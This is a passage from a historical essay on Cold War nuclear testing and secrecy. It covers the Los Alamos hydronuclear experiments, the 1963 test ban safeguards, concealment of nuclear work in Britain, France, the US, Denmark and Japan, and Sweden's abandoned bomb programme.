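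### Experiments that did not count as tests

Some nuclear experiments continued in secret during the moratorium. In the Los Alamos report *Hydronuclear Experiments*, Thorn and Westervelt (1987) explain that a fear of accidents prompted these experiments.

A fission bomb uses ordinary explosives to squeeze its uranium or plutonium. In a plane crash, those explosives might go off at a single point, and designers wanted to be sure this would not cause a nuclear explosion. Older bombs kept the explosives and the nuclear material apart until they were needed. That was much harder with a newer type of trigger for hydrogen bombs, which the laboratories had introduced in 1955. It contained small amounts of fusion fuel, which boosted the fission, so the trigger could be lighter and more efficient.

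In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists warned that the safety of a design could depend on exactly where the explosives first went off. This raised doubts about four weapons that had entered service the year before. The military restricted how crews could handle them and in some cases halted production. Normally the laboratory would have tested the weapons, but the test moratorium ruled that out.

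Los Alamos proposed to set off the explosives around so little uranium or plutonium that no nuclear reaction could occur. Its scientists would then add a little more of the metal in each experiment, and stop once they could judge whether the real weapon was safe. Eisenhower approved, on the understanding that this was "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out the first experiment on 12 January 1960 and 35 in all, most or all of them in holes no more than about 100 feet deep. The most powerful released as much nuclear energy as 0.4 pounds of high explosive, several million times less than Rainier.

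The experiments showed that one weapon needed a safer trigger, and by luck the laboratory had tested a suitable one before the moratorium. Another weapon had to wait until testing resumed. In 1966 an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the explosives in one of its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt say that a nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without the changes.

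The government prepared a public announcement in case it needed one, but never made it. Few people outside Los Alamos noticed the experiments until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, described them in a 1976 memoir. The experiments were concealed, and they took this form because of the moratorium, but they were a poor way to keep developing weapons in secret. Thorn and Westervelt say that such experiments contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons, because boosting starts only after a much larger fission reaction than they produce.

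Their report also contains some of the best evidence that the moratorium slowed the Americans down. Within a year many of the laboratory's testing experts had moved to other work, and it had to build a new team. They conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble if it stops testing. But they wrote for a laboratory that depended on tests, and part of the trouble came from putting weapons into service before anyone properly understood the last safety tests. They also acknowledge that by 1958 the Americans had done the key tests for later cruise missiles and missiles with several warheads.

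The Soviet Union carried out about 100 similar experiments over the life of its programme. It must also have been preparing to resume full tests while it was still observing the moratorium, because it started testing the day after abandoning it and could not have organised such a series in a day. It carried out 59 tests by the end of 1961, about one every two days, while the United States carried out ten.

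Governments still disagree about how small an explosion must be to not count as a test. In the late 1970s President Carter's officials decided that a complete test ban should allow experiments with explosive yields of up to 100 pounds. A treaty signed in 1996 bans any nuclear explosion, but it has never come into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and no country had openly tested since North Korea in 2017. The United States has accused Russia and China of breaking the zero-yield standard with very small underground tests, which both countries deny. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries, but the energy secretary soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

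### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in return

The Joint Chiefs feared that a treaty would leave the laboratories without work and the public less willing to pay for defence. In a secret paper of 12 August 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they accepted the treaty provided that the government adopted four "safeguards":

- **Underground tests:** a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme to improve American weapons.
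- **Laboratories:** modern facilities and enough interesting work to attract and keep good scientists.
- **Readiness:** the ability to resume tests in the air promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it.
- **Monitoring:** better ways to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Senators wanted to be sure Kennedy would keep to these terms. On 10 September he sent the leaders of both parties a letter of "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* says the letter was instrumental in winning over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and that the Senate followed.

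Kennedy therefore won approval for limits on testing partly by promising to keep developing weapons. It is hard to know whether he would have run a smaller programme without that promise, since the laboratories were already testing underground at a high rate. But the promise made it harder for him or his successors to cut back.

The readiness safeguard weakened over time. In 1976 President Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric tests. The Congressional Research Service explains that keeping crews and equipment ready was expensive, underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, and resuming atmospheric tests would probably have been unpopular. In 1993 Congress barred any spending on the capability.

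### What the laboratories gave up

In the same paper the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out what the United States would lose. The Soviet Union was ahead in very high-yield weapons, and the Americans would not be able to catch up. But the Soviets could probably use underground tests to catch up in small battlefield weapons, where the Americans led. The armed forces could no longer test-fire a complete weapon in realistic conditions. They would also learn less about how explosions affected ships, missiles and radar. The Chiefs worried that the Soviets might know more about "blackout", in which a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere blinds the radar that guides a missile defence.

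Very large tests were impractical underground because of the depth they required. Under the depth rule, a 15-megaton explosion like Bravo would have needed a hole almost two miles deep, and the Soviet 50-megaton bomb would have needed one nearly three miles deep. These figures are rough because the rule was meant for much smaller explosions in Nevada. The largest American underground test, Cannikin in 1971, had a yield of about 5 megatons.

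Yet the Chiefs did not much mind losing the largest bombs. They had not thought such weapons important before, and they expected the weapons they had or could still develop to be enough. They also hoped the treaty would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing, which they thought would make up for the technical losses.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Maxwell Taylor, testified in favour of the treaty, as did the defence secretary and the heads of the AEC and the CIA, Time reported. All but one of the committee's witnesses thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, according to a speech in the Congressional Record, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), which probably made the losses easier to accept.

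Even these estimates may have been too pessimistic, because nobody knew in 1963 how much the laboratories could learn from underground tests. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said the tests since 1963 had provided fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable missiles were to nuclear explosions. Without those tests, he said, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Walske had a programme to defend and may have exaggerated, but both missiles carried several warheads and were among the most important new American weapons of the period.

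Underground testing took more time and effort. Crews had to dig and seal a hole for each test, then drill again to recover samples, and an accident like Baneberry could stop testing for months. The United States still conducted 56 tests in 1968.

### Less fallout and less protest

The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed weapons development. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, and by 1963 the amount of carbon-14 in the Northern Hemisphere's air had almost doubled. It then began to fall, and by the early 1970s about half the excess was gone. Carbon-14 takes thousands of years to decay, so the level fell because oceans and plants absorbed it while few new tests added more. Strontium-90 in American milk also peaked at about the time of the treaty and then declined.

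The people who had campaigned against strontium in milk got most of what they wanted. France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, but their atmospheric tests, including a few French ones before 1963, make up only 73 of the 528 that the Arms Control Association counts worldwide.

Many activists then stopped campaigning. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer describes a sharp drop in public concern after 1963. He reports that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964, and the subject soon disappeared from the polls. His explanations include that the test ban treaty made people feel safer than they were, and that the danger became harder to picture because underground tests produced no mushroom clouds and very little fallout. He also mentions hopes for peaceful atomic energy, the reassuring theories of nuclear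 strategists and the Vietnam War, which took up the attention of many activists.

The treaty very probably played a large part in the decline, but it is hard to say how large, because the Cuban missile crisis had passed and relations with Moscow were improving too. Teller and Libby had thought in 1958 that people would accept testing without fallout, which the State Department doubted. At least in the United States, Teller and Libby's view now seemed more accurate, since the government was setting off a nuclear device every nine or ten days and few people protested.

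People still objected strongly to underground tests that they thought might harm them. Many feared that Cannikin, a test the AEC planned for the Alaskan island of Amchitka, would cause an earthquake or a tidal wave. In September 1971 a group of protesters sailed from Vancouver towards the island, and their campaign grew into Greenpeace. The AEC carried out the test that November anyway, but it never tested on Amchitka again.

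## Did governments hide nuclear work from their own voters?

Governments hid much of their nuclear work from their own voters, but public opposition explains only part of this secrecy. Britain began developing its bomb in secret when hardly anyone was protesting. U.S. officials withheld facts about fallout partly because they feared the public's reaction, and later had to release many of those facts. Opposition most clearly led to concealment in Denmark and Japan, where governments told voters one thing about American nuclear weapons and told Washington another.

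Secrecy could keep a fact from the Soviet Union, an ally and the public at the same time, so it is often hard to tell who officials wanted to hide it from. It helps to know whether the Soviet Union could have worked the fact out anyway, and what reasons officials gave in private.

### Britain and France start in secret

On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb. Most of the cabinet did not know. Attlee left out two senior ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, who had objected to the cost a few months earlier. Parliament found out on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, answered a question that the government had arranged. He told MPs that Britain was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones, and refused to say more. The announcement attracted little attention. When Churchill returned to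 office in 1951, he was surprised to find that Labour had spent about £100 million on the project without telling Parliament.

Attlee later explained that he did not think some of his colleagues could be trusted with secrets of this kind. He also had to consider Washington, because the 1946 Atomic Energy Act had cut Britain off from American research and London still hoped to regain access. Secrecy also spared him an argument with the left of his own party. But the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament would not be founded for more than ten years, and the ministers he excluded had objected to the cost.

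Britain's next big decision came after the Bravo test, when people were much more worried. Churchill's cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954 and announced it the following February. That was a delay of seven months, compared with sixteen for the atomic bomb, even though the hydrogen bomb was far more controversial. If opposition made governments hide such decisions, the second delay should have been longer.

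France is a harder case. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France met his ministers in December 1954 to discuss a bomb, and within days a secret office inside the French atomic energy commission was working on one. In April 1955 his successor, Edgar Faure, announced that France was giving up research on atomic weapons. The next month, three of Faure's ministers signed a secret agreement to pay for the programme. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in 1956, at first supported a European plan that would have ruled out a French bomb, but by the end of the year his government had agreed to prepare for a test. In April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered a test for early 1960. Charles de Gaulle took power that June, confirmed the order and made the bomb an open national aim.

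These governments were short-lived coalitions of parties that disagreed about the bomb, and they were negotiating with neighbours who might have objected. France also had organised opposition, including a Communist-led campaign that had collected millions of French signatures against atomic weapons in 1950. Faure's announcement did much more than keep technical details from Moscow, so he evidently expected trouble if the truth came out, probably from voters, his coalition partners and France's allies.

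### What Americans were not told about fallout

The AEC worried about public opinion long before there were marches against nuclear weapons. In April 1947, one of its officials ordered staff to keep documents about radiation experiments on humans secret if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits. No movement had demanded an end to such experiments, because almost nobody knew about them. The AEC was trying to prevent opposition it expected, so officials may have kept a secret because of voters even when nobody was protesting.

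In May 1953, after a Nevada test had dropped fallout on towns in Utah, Eisenhower similarly advised the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, to keep people "confused" about fission and fusion. Soviet physicists knew the difference, so the confusion can only have been meant for the public.

After the Bravo test, the Atomic Energy Commission took almost a year to tell Americans how far deadly fallout could travel. On 15 February 1955 it published *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, which drew partly on information it had kept secret until then. According to the report, about 7,000 square miles downwind of Bravo had been so contaminated that survival might have depended on leaving quickly or taking shelter. 160 miles away, the fallout would have threatened the lives of about half of those who stayed outdoors for 36 hours. The commission added that a basement would cut the radiation to about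 a tenth. It also presented the danger as a reason to test, arguing that without the tests the country would not have known about it.

Some of the delay had a real security reason, because fallout contains clues to how a bomb works. Japanese chemists who analysed the ash from the *Lucky Dragon* found uranium-237, a sign that much of Bravo's energy had come from splitting ordinary uranium. But once that ash was in Japanese laboratories, the AEC had less to protect. By the end of 1954 the American physicist Ralph Lapp was publishing his own estimates of how far fallout could spread.

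Officials had also been putting off announcements about the effects of nuclear weapons, partly because they worried about the reaction abroad. They delayed even announcements that they thought Congress and the American public needed, so Americans had to wait for advice on their own safety. When the February report came out, the foreign reaction was milder than expected, partly because Britain's hydrogen bomb decision and a French political crisis took up the front pages. The officials who followed the reaction concluded that they no longer needed to hold such announcements back, although they still wanted to time them with foreign opinion in mind.

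The AEC went furthest in Project Sunshine, a study that began in secret in 1953 to measure how much strontium-90 the tests were spreading worldwide. Its scientists collected soil, milk and human bones. They particularly wanted bones from babies and young children, whose growing skeletons take up strontium fastest. They obtained remains from several countries, generally without asking the families, and told some of the people who supplied them that the study was about natural radium. At a closed meeting in January 1955, Libby, the AEC commissioner, said that anyone who knew "how to do a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country.

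Fear of foreign intelligence cannot explain the cover story about radium. A foreign intelligence service might have wanted the results, because the world's total strontium gave some indication of how much fission the tests had produced. But Libby began publishing some of the strontium figures within a couple of years, while the details of how the AEC had obtained the bones, which would have disgusted people, stayed largely hidden until the 1990s.

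### Films, exhibitions and the friendly atom

Officials also tried to change what people thought. On 1 April 1954, the day after Strauss said that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, the government released film and photographs of the 1952 Mike test. The film showed the fireball's size against the Manhattan skyline. This seems unlikely to have calmed people, and it may not have been meant to, since the government also wanted Americans to take civil defence seriously and the Soviet Union to take the bomb seriously.

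Atoms for Peace was a much larger campaign, and it started before Bravo. It grew out of a plan to speak frankly to Americans about the arms race, but Eisenhower found the early drafts too grim and wanted something more hopeful. In December 1953 he proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare, managed much of the drafting. The Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated American agencies' foreign policy work, later reported that the London *Economist* had called a proposal, almost certainly this one, "genuine psychological warfare".

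American information officers took the message abroad in films and travelling exhibitions. One exhibition, co-sponsored by a major newspaper, the *Yomiuri*, opened in Tokyo in November 1955 and drew more than 350,000 visitors before going on to other cities, including Hiroshima. A real programme backed the publicity, with research reactors, training for foreign scientists and, from 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many Japanese people came to like the idea of nuclear power, but the surveys of 1957 and 1958 show that most still wanted an end to nuclear tests.

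The government was more cautious about showing people the tests. The Operations Coordinating Board expected that planned tests in Nevada and the Pacific would cause problems with opinion abroad, "especially in the Far East", and offered to advise other agencies on what to tell the public. For the Hardtack series of 1958, officials planned to announce every explosion expected to reach 200 kilotons, which left them free to say nothing about smaller ones. That July the board discussed releasing a few pictures of a test and of the weapon. According to the CIA's *Resume of OCB Luncheon Meeting, 9 July 1958* (1958), the AEC objected to any photographs of the explosion, although the government had shown the Mike fireball on television in 1954.

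### Congress and the health department step in

By 1957 fallout had been an issue in a presidential election, and Schweitzer's radio appeal had just been broadcast around the world. In late May and June a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held public hearings on fallout. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who supported nuclear weapons and testing, called scientists from inside the AEC and critics from outside it. The printed record runs to about 2,000 pages.

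The witnesses largely agreed on how much fallout there was but disagreed about what small doses would do to people. Anyone who followed the hearings could therefore see that the AEC's assurances depended on an unsettled question. Holifield later accused the AEC of routinely playing down the danger. He wanted the tests to continue, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

In March 1959, Senator Clinton Anderson, who now chaired the full committee, released a letter from the Defense Department. The department's scientists had found that strontium-90 stayed in the stratosphere for about two years. The AEC had assumed it stayed there several times as long. Strontium-90 that fell sooner had less time to decay, and more of it would reach farms in the Northern Hemisphere. The committee held a second round of hearings that May.

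On 14 August Eisenhower set up a Federal Radiation Council, chaired by the secretary of health, education and welfare, to advise him on safety standards. He also gave that secretary's department the main responsibility for interpreting radiation measurements. This addressed a long-standing complaint that the AEC both set off the explosions and told people they were safe. The transfer was only partial, because the AEC's chairman had a seat on the council and the AEC continued to regulate its own plants and laboratories.

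Citizens had begun collecting evidence too. From December 1958, a group of scientists and residents in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth so the group could measure the strontium in them. It received around 300,000 teeth over the next decade or so. Researchers on Project Sunshine had sought much the same information by taking bones from dead children without telling their parents.

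Public pressure therefore made the American government more open about fallout, at least from 1957. It worked through a free press, an elected legislature and scientists who could speak without losing their jobs. It also worked because fallout was physical evidence that outsiders could collect themselves, whereas they had no similar way to check what an American warship was carrying.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

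In the 1950s the United States placed nuclear weapons in allied countries, where some voters did not want them. In *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella*, Kristensen (1999) traces the standard American answer to questions about these weapons to a State Department meeting on 2 January 1958. Eleven officials agreed that the United States would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons in any other country. On 13 January the Pentagon put the policy into effect and told its officials to discourage foreign governments from making their own statements.

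Officials later defended the policy as a way to confuse Soviet planners and protect ships and bases from sabotage. In the Nuclear Information Project's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006), Kristensen argues that the policy's real use was to get around political and public opposition. The January 1958 wording partly supports this, since it deals with questions from foreign governments and mentions neither Soviet planners nor saboteurs. But it doesn't mention protesters either, so any link to public opposition is indirect, through foreign governments that were asking because their own parliaments and newspapers were asking them.

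An exchange with Italy makes the military explanation look weaker. On 19 December 1957 the Italian defence minister, Paolo Emilio Taviani, told the American defence secretary, Neil McElroy, that he would like to announce that atomic weapons had been in Italy for more than a year. He thought this would reassure Italians, since nothing had gone wrong in that time. McElroy saw no objection and said the Americans would be prepared to confirm it. But within weeks, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Italy*, Dulles wrote that he would prefer Taviani to say nothing, and that American officials would neither confirm nor deny the weapons' presence if he made the announcement.

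The Americans seem to have made the change because they now wanted a single answer for every country. If they confirmed that there were weapons in Italy, people in Denmark or Japan would draw conclusions from Washington's refusal to answer them. Military secrecy is a less likely reason, because McElroy would hardly have agreed so easily if the location of the weapons had been a vital secret. The US Navy still has a policy of neither confirming nor denying, according to *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2025).

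### Greenland

In the autumn of 1957 the United States wanted to store nuclear weapons at Thule, its air base in north-western Greenland, which was Danish territory. It believed a 1951 defence agreement already allowed this, and some Americans would have preferred not to raise the matter. *No nuclear arms on Danish soil, or what?* (Paamand 2022), a Danish peace activist's account, quotes an internal American note suggesting that Denmark might "rather not know officially". But the American ambassador, Val Peterson, felt morally obliged to be frank. On 13 November he asked the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether Denmark wished to be told before any weapons arrived.

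Hansen said that the question had "serious psychological and political implications" and asked for a few days. On 18 November he handed Peterson a note that he described as informal, personal and highly secret, with one copy for each side. He wrote that he had no need to comment because the Americans had not presented a concrete plan or asked what Denmark thought, and Washington took this as permission. According to the State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, he was adamant that there should be no publicity "now or later".

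A few weeks later Hansen told a NATO meeting that Denmark would not accept nuclear warheads on its soil under present circumstances. The first bombs reached Thule in February 1958. The Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate* lists four hydrogen bombs there that year and 48 warheads for anti-aircraft missiles from 1959 to 1965. From 1961 to 1968, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs also flew over Greenland almost every day.

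Hansen's motive is easier to establish than most. His coalition, formed after the May 1957 election, included a party that firmly opposed nuclear weapons. Earlier that spring, the defence minister had accepted American missiles in principle, and ministers had misled voters about this related matter too. *Den størst mulige fleksibilitet. Dansk atomvåbenpolitik 1956-1960*, a study of Danish nuclear policy, identifies the coming election as the main obstacle to accepting the missiles formally. Paamand reports that ministers kept the deal out of the campaign because they expected some parties to use it for propaganda.

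Danish opposition still had some effect. It kept American nuclear warheads out of Denmark itself in peacetime, although Paamand writes that the ones meant for Danish forces were stored in a depot just across the German border. It did not keep the weapons out of Greenland, where very few Danish voters lived.

The secret nearly came out on 21 January 1968, two days before another Danish election, when a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near Thule. The next day, according to the State Department, Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag declared that planes carrying nuclear weapons could not fly over Greenland. American officials privately reminded the Danish ambassador of Hansen's note and suggested a bland public statement about regular consultation. Denmark then asked for a binding ban covering Greenland and its airspace, and the two governments reached a new agreement after four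 months of talks.

Even so, the Danish foreign minister assured reporters in 1995 that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground in Greenland. A few days later, the US government informed him by letter that they had been.

### Japan's ports

Japanese governments faced much stronger opposition than Danish ones, and they began giving false assurances earlier. In June 1955 the foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, told parliament that the American ambassador had agreed not to bring in atomic bombs without Japan's approval. The ambassador had not agreed to this, and within weeks Shigemitsu wrote to him that nothing said in parliament committed the United States to anything. Kristensen quotes the line "there was in fact no such understanding" from a secret 1957 State Department report. By then Washington had decided to support Shigemitsu's version in public, because the truth might have caused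 a political crisis.

The United States and Japan signed a new security treaty in 1960. Alongside it, they agreed that the United States would consult Japan before "introducing" nuclear weapons, and they secretly recorded what "introducing" meant. The Americans took it to mean placing weapons on Japanese soil. Under that reading, American warships could carry nuclear weapons into Japanese ports without consultation.

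The Japanese side may not have understood it that way in 1960. Wampler (2009) describes an April 1963 meeting where the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, raised the subject with the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira. Ohira did not have a Japanese copy of the secret record, so Reischauer took him through the English one. Ohira accepted the American reading, and according to the Pentagon no later Japanese government challenged it. In December 1965 the aircraft carrier *Ticonderoga* docked at Yokosuka carrying nuclear weapons, two days after losing a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Okinawa. Two years later the prime minister, Eisaku Sato, promised parliament that Japan would never make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them in.

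The Japanese public did force the Americans to change their plans. In Kristensen's account, the United States agreed in 1960 to stop keeping nuclear weapons on land in Japan in return for continued access for its ships. It went on storing them on Okinawa, which it governed until 1972 and whose people had no vote in Japanese elections. Opposition therefore removed the weapons from bases on Japan's main islands, but not from Okinawa or from the ships, whose cargo nobody would discuss.

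Wampler concludes that the arrangements stayed secret mainly because of political sensitivities in Japan. The governing party denied them for decades and might have suffered badly if it had told the truth. It lost power in 2009. The next year, an official panel confirmed "a tacit agreement" on port calls, according to Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* (2010).

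### Did opposition push the work itself into hiding?

Denmark and Japan hid where the United States put finished weapons. Neither government was hiding a laboratory or a bomb factory, and the Americans would have designed and built the same weapons even if Hansen had refused.

The timing mostly suggests that public opposition did not drive weapons development into secrecy. American secrecy about designs and production was already very tight in the late 1940s, when most voters supported it. The best exception is the hydronuclear experiments that Los Alamos carried out quietly during the moratorium, but these were of little use for designing new weapons.

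Secrecy was also risky, and American officials did not always think the risk was worth taking. In 1960 they considered storing nuclear weapons in Iceland, another NATO ally where many people disliked the American base. According to Gizmodo's report on a declassified State Department summary from that June, Ambassador Tyler Thompson thought doing so without asking the Icelandic government would probably be a mistake. Officials reluctantly accepted that the risks outweighed the benefits.

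## Did opposition stop any country from building the bomb?

Danish and Japanese voters were arguing about American weapons, while people in Sweden and Switzerland had to decide whether their countries should build their own. Many experts expected every country that could build the bomb to do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in a 1960 pamphlet that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability (quoted by Carl Robichaud in Asterisk).

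Public opposition was one reason Sweden did not build the bomb. Opponents divided the governing party so badly that it kept postponing the decision, though they never won the argument outright. During the delay, the Swedish armed forces lost interest, and American policy made a Swedish bomb harder to build and less necessary. Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons, and campaigns in West Germany and Britain failed to change government policy.

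### How close Sweden came

Sweden belonged to no alliance and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic Sea. On 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, the armed forces asked the new defence research institute, FOA, what it could find out about the bomb. From 1949 FOA worked with AB Atomenergi, a government-controlled company developing nuclear power. FOA would study the weapon, and the company would build reactors that could make both electricity and plutonium.

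Until 1953, American policy aimed mainly to keep Sweden from getting the materials, know-how and equipment for a weapon, according to *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*, a study from the Swedish radiation safety authority. Swedish engineers therefore chose reactors that could run on ordinary uranium from Swedish mines. These reactors need heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and Sweden could buy some from Norway. In the reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant then has to separate. To get plutonium for weapons, operators also have to change the fuel often, because an unwanted isotope, plutonium-240, builds up if they leave it in too long. Frequent changes are inconvenient in a power station, so the same reactors were never well suited to both civil and military use.

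*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) uses FOA's declassified files to work out how far the research got. In November 1955, FOA's scientists described a bomb weighing about 100 kilograms, with 6 kilograms of plutonium. They thought Sweden could produce the first one in eight to ten years, or perhaps two years sooner if it hurried. By July 1958, they expected a prototype in 1966 if the government decided to go ahead within a year. The aim was to have about 100 small weapons to use against an invading force.

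Sweden lacked plutonium. FOA used only about 0.7 kilograms in all its research, and Sweden never built the separation plant. A Swedish journalist, Christer Larsson, claimed in the 1980s that the country had been six months from a bomb in 1965. Jonter rejects this but thinks Sweden could probably have built one within two years. Even that seems optimistic, since the armed forces estimated in 1965 that it would take five and a half years to go from decision to production.

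### The governing party splits

Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for one. The Conservatives soon supported him. The Social Democrats, who led the government, were divided. Their prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first wanted Sweden to have the bomb.

*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) describes the party board's first formal discussion of the bomb, in February 1956. Inga Thorsson, who chaired the party's women's federation, announced that the federation would publicly oppose the bomb. She and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, walked out. Erlander persuaded the board to postpone the decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish decision to build weapons would complicate disarmament talks.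 Both factions could accept a delay because it gave opponents time to campaign and supporters time to prepare.

Thorsson organised local meetings against the bomb. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into the Action Group against Swedish Atomic Bombs, or AMSA. The group sent prominent speakers to debates around the country, and it barred communists from speaking for it or holding leading positions so that nobody could dismiss it as a Soviet front. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies also publicly opposed the bomb. Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959.

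In 1957, 40% of Swedes wanted the bomb, 36% did not and 24% were unsure. By 1965 only 17% wanted it and 69% did not. Opinion shifted much more than in any of the American polls on testing, but most of the shift must have come after the government had begun to stall. When parliament put off the bomb in July 1958, the most recent of these polls showed slightly more people for it than against, so Erlander was not following a national majority. His diary shows that he was worried about a split in his own party, and a determined minority was enough to threaten one.

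The government also helped change people's minds. The foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed the bomb and campaigned for disarmament at the United Nations, where Sweden proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests in January 1957. *Atomic Bombast* (Cole 1996) argues that years of such talk from Swedish leaders helped turn the public against nuclear weapons, which made it too politically damaging for those leaders to build any. If so, the 69% was partly a result of government policy as well as a constraint on it.

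### What "protection research" covered

In July 1958 FOA drew up two research programmes. The "device programme" would prepare Sweden to make nuclear weapons, and the "protection programme" would study how to defend the country against other countries' nuclear weapons. Parliament approved the protection programme and left open whether to build a bomb.

The two programmes did not differ much in staff or cost. FOA estimated that the device programme would need 395 people and about 120 million kronor, while the protection programme, the cautious option, would need 283 people (72% as many) and 100 million kronor (83% as much).

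Scientists need to know how a bomb works to protect people from it, so research on protection was hard to separate from research on design. In December 1959 a Social Democratic committee ruled out research aimed directly at making weapons. In May 1960 the government also told FOA not to gather basic technical and economic information for making them. Yet that spring and summer AB Atomenergi completed detailed studies for FOA on producing weapons-grade plutonium, including the cost and staffing of a factory. In 1962 a group working for the commander-in-chief, with close help from FOA, produced a plan for 100 weapons. From that year on, the government left the ban out of FOA's instructions.

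Larsson accused a small group of ministers, officers and scientists of deceiving parliament. A government inquiry in 1987, led by the defence ministry lawyer Olof Forssberg, concluded that FOA had always stayed within the rules. Jonter finds that FOA did go beyond its instructions a few times, and that the government must have known roughly what was going on. He suspects that ministers stopped setting limits because, with opposition growing, they did not dare to ask parliament for permission to do more. But parliament's defence committee had the right to see the secret papers, and most members didn't look into the matter.

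If Jonter is right, Sweden is a better example of opposition driving weapons research out of sight than the small Los Alamos experiments during the moratorium. Swedish ministers gave a reassuring name, the protection programme, to work that many of their own supporters opposed. The name still limited what FOA could do. In 1960 the government refused FOA 5.6 million kronor to prepare a weapon design, and the programme excluded weapons-grade plutonium, without which the scientists could do little more than plan.

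### Why the programme ended

While the government waited, a Swedish bomb became harder to build. By 1962 planners had pushed the expected date of the first weapon back from 1966 to 1972 because the civil reactors were running late. The United States had also begun to sell enriched uranium cheaply to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This fuel suited reactors cooled with ordinary water, whose spent fuel is a poorer source of bomb material. Once the Swedish power industry switched to these reactors, the armed forces would have needed an expensive reactor of their own.

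Jonter concludes that the low price was political, although Glenn Seaborg, then chair of the AEC, assured a Swedish scientist in 1963 that it was not. By 1960 the US government had adopted a firm policy against a Swedish bomb, partly because it feared that many other countries would follow if such a peaceful democracy built one.

The Swedish armed forces were losing interest too. Army and navy officers feared that the air force would get most of the money for nuclear weapons, while air force officers feared that they would lose their new fighter aircraft if Sweden built the bomb. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research funds.

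By then many officers also believed that the United States would protect Sweden anyway. A secret American policy paper of 1960 said that the United States should be ready to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but Swedish commanders sensed a change in American attitudes and inferred that the United States would help. *Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole 1994) calls this reasoning astonishing, and it was a remarkable basis for a neutral country's defence. It still allowed officers and the Conservative Party to give up the bomb without appearing to leave the country undefended.

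In 1966 the Swedish government refused to pay for preparations that would have shortened the time needed to build a weapon, which effectively ended its weapons programme. In August 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, lists rising public opposition as one cause of Sweden's decision not to build the bomb, along with American pressure, the needs of civil nuclear power and stronger international norms. Cole adds that the Soviet Union had warned Sweden that no nuclear deterrent could be neutral, and that Swedish leaders came to think a bomb would attract an attack. He also argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all together.

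Cost was probably less decisive than Cole suggests. In 1962 the planners estimated that 100 weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and how the weapons would be delivered. They expected this to take about 5% of the defence budget from 1965 to 1975. They wanted the bomb and may have guessed low, but even twice their estimate would have been only about 10% of the budget. The rivalry between the services suggests that officers cared more about which service would pay than about the total cost.

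Opposition probably mattered most between 1956 and 1960, when the other reasons for giving up were still weak. The military leadership still wanted the bomb, Washington had not yet settled its policy, and FOA was ready to start. A united Social Democratic party might well have approved the device programme in 1958, and Sweden could then have had a bomb by the early 1970s, though the same reactor delays and American pressure might have stopped it anyway. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, gives the protests only a small part of the credit, although he also thinks going ahead would have torn the party apart. Those two judgements are hard to reconcile unless the party would have been just as divided without an outside campaign. That is at least possible, since Thorsson's walkout came two years before AMSA existed.

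### Switzerland votes against a ban

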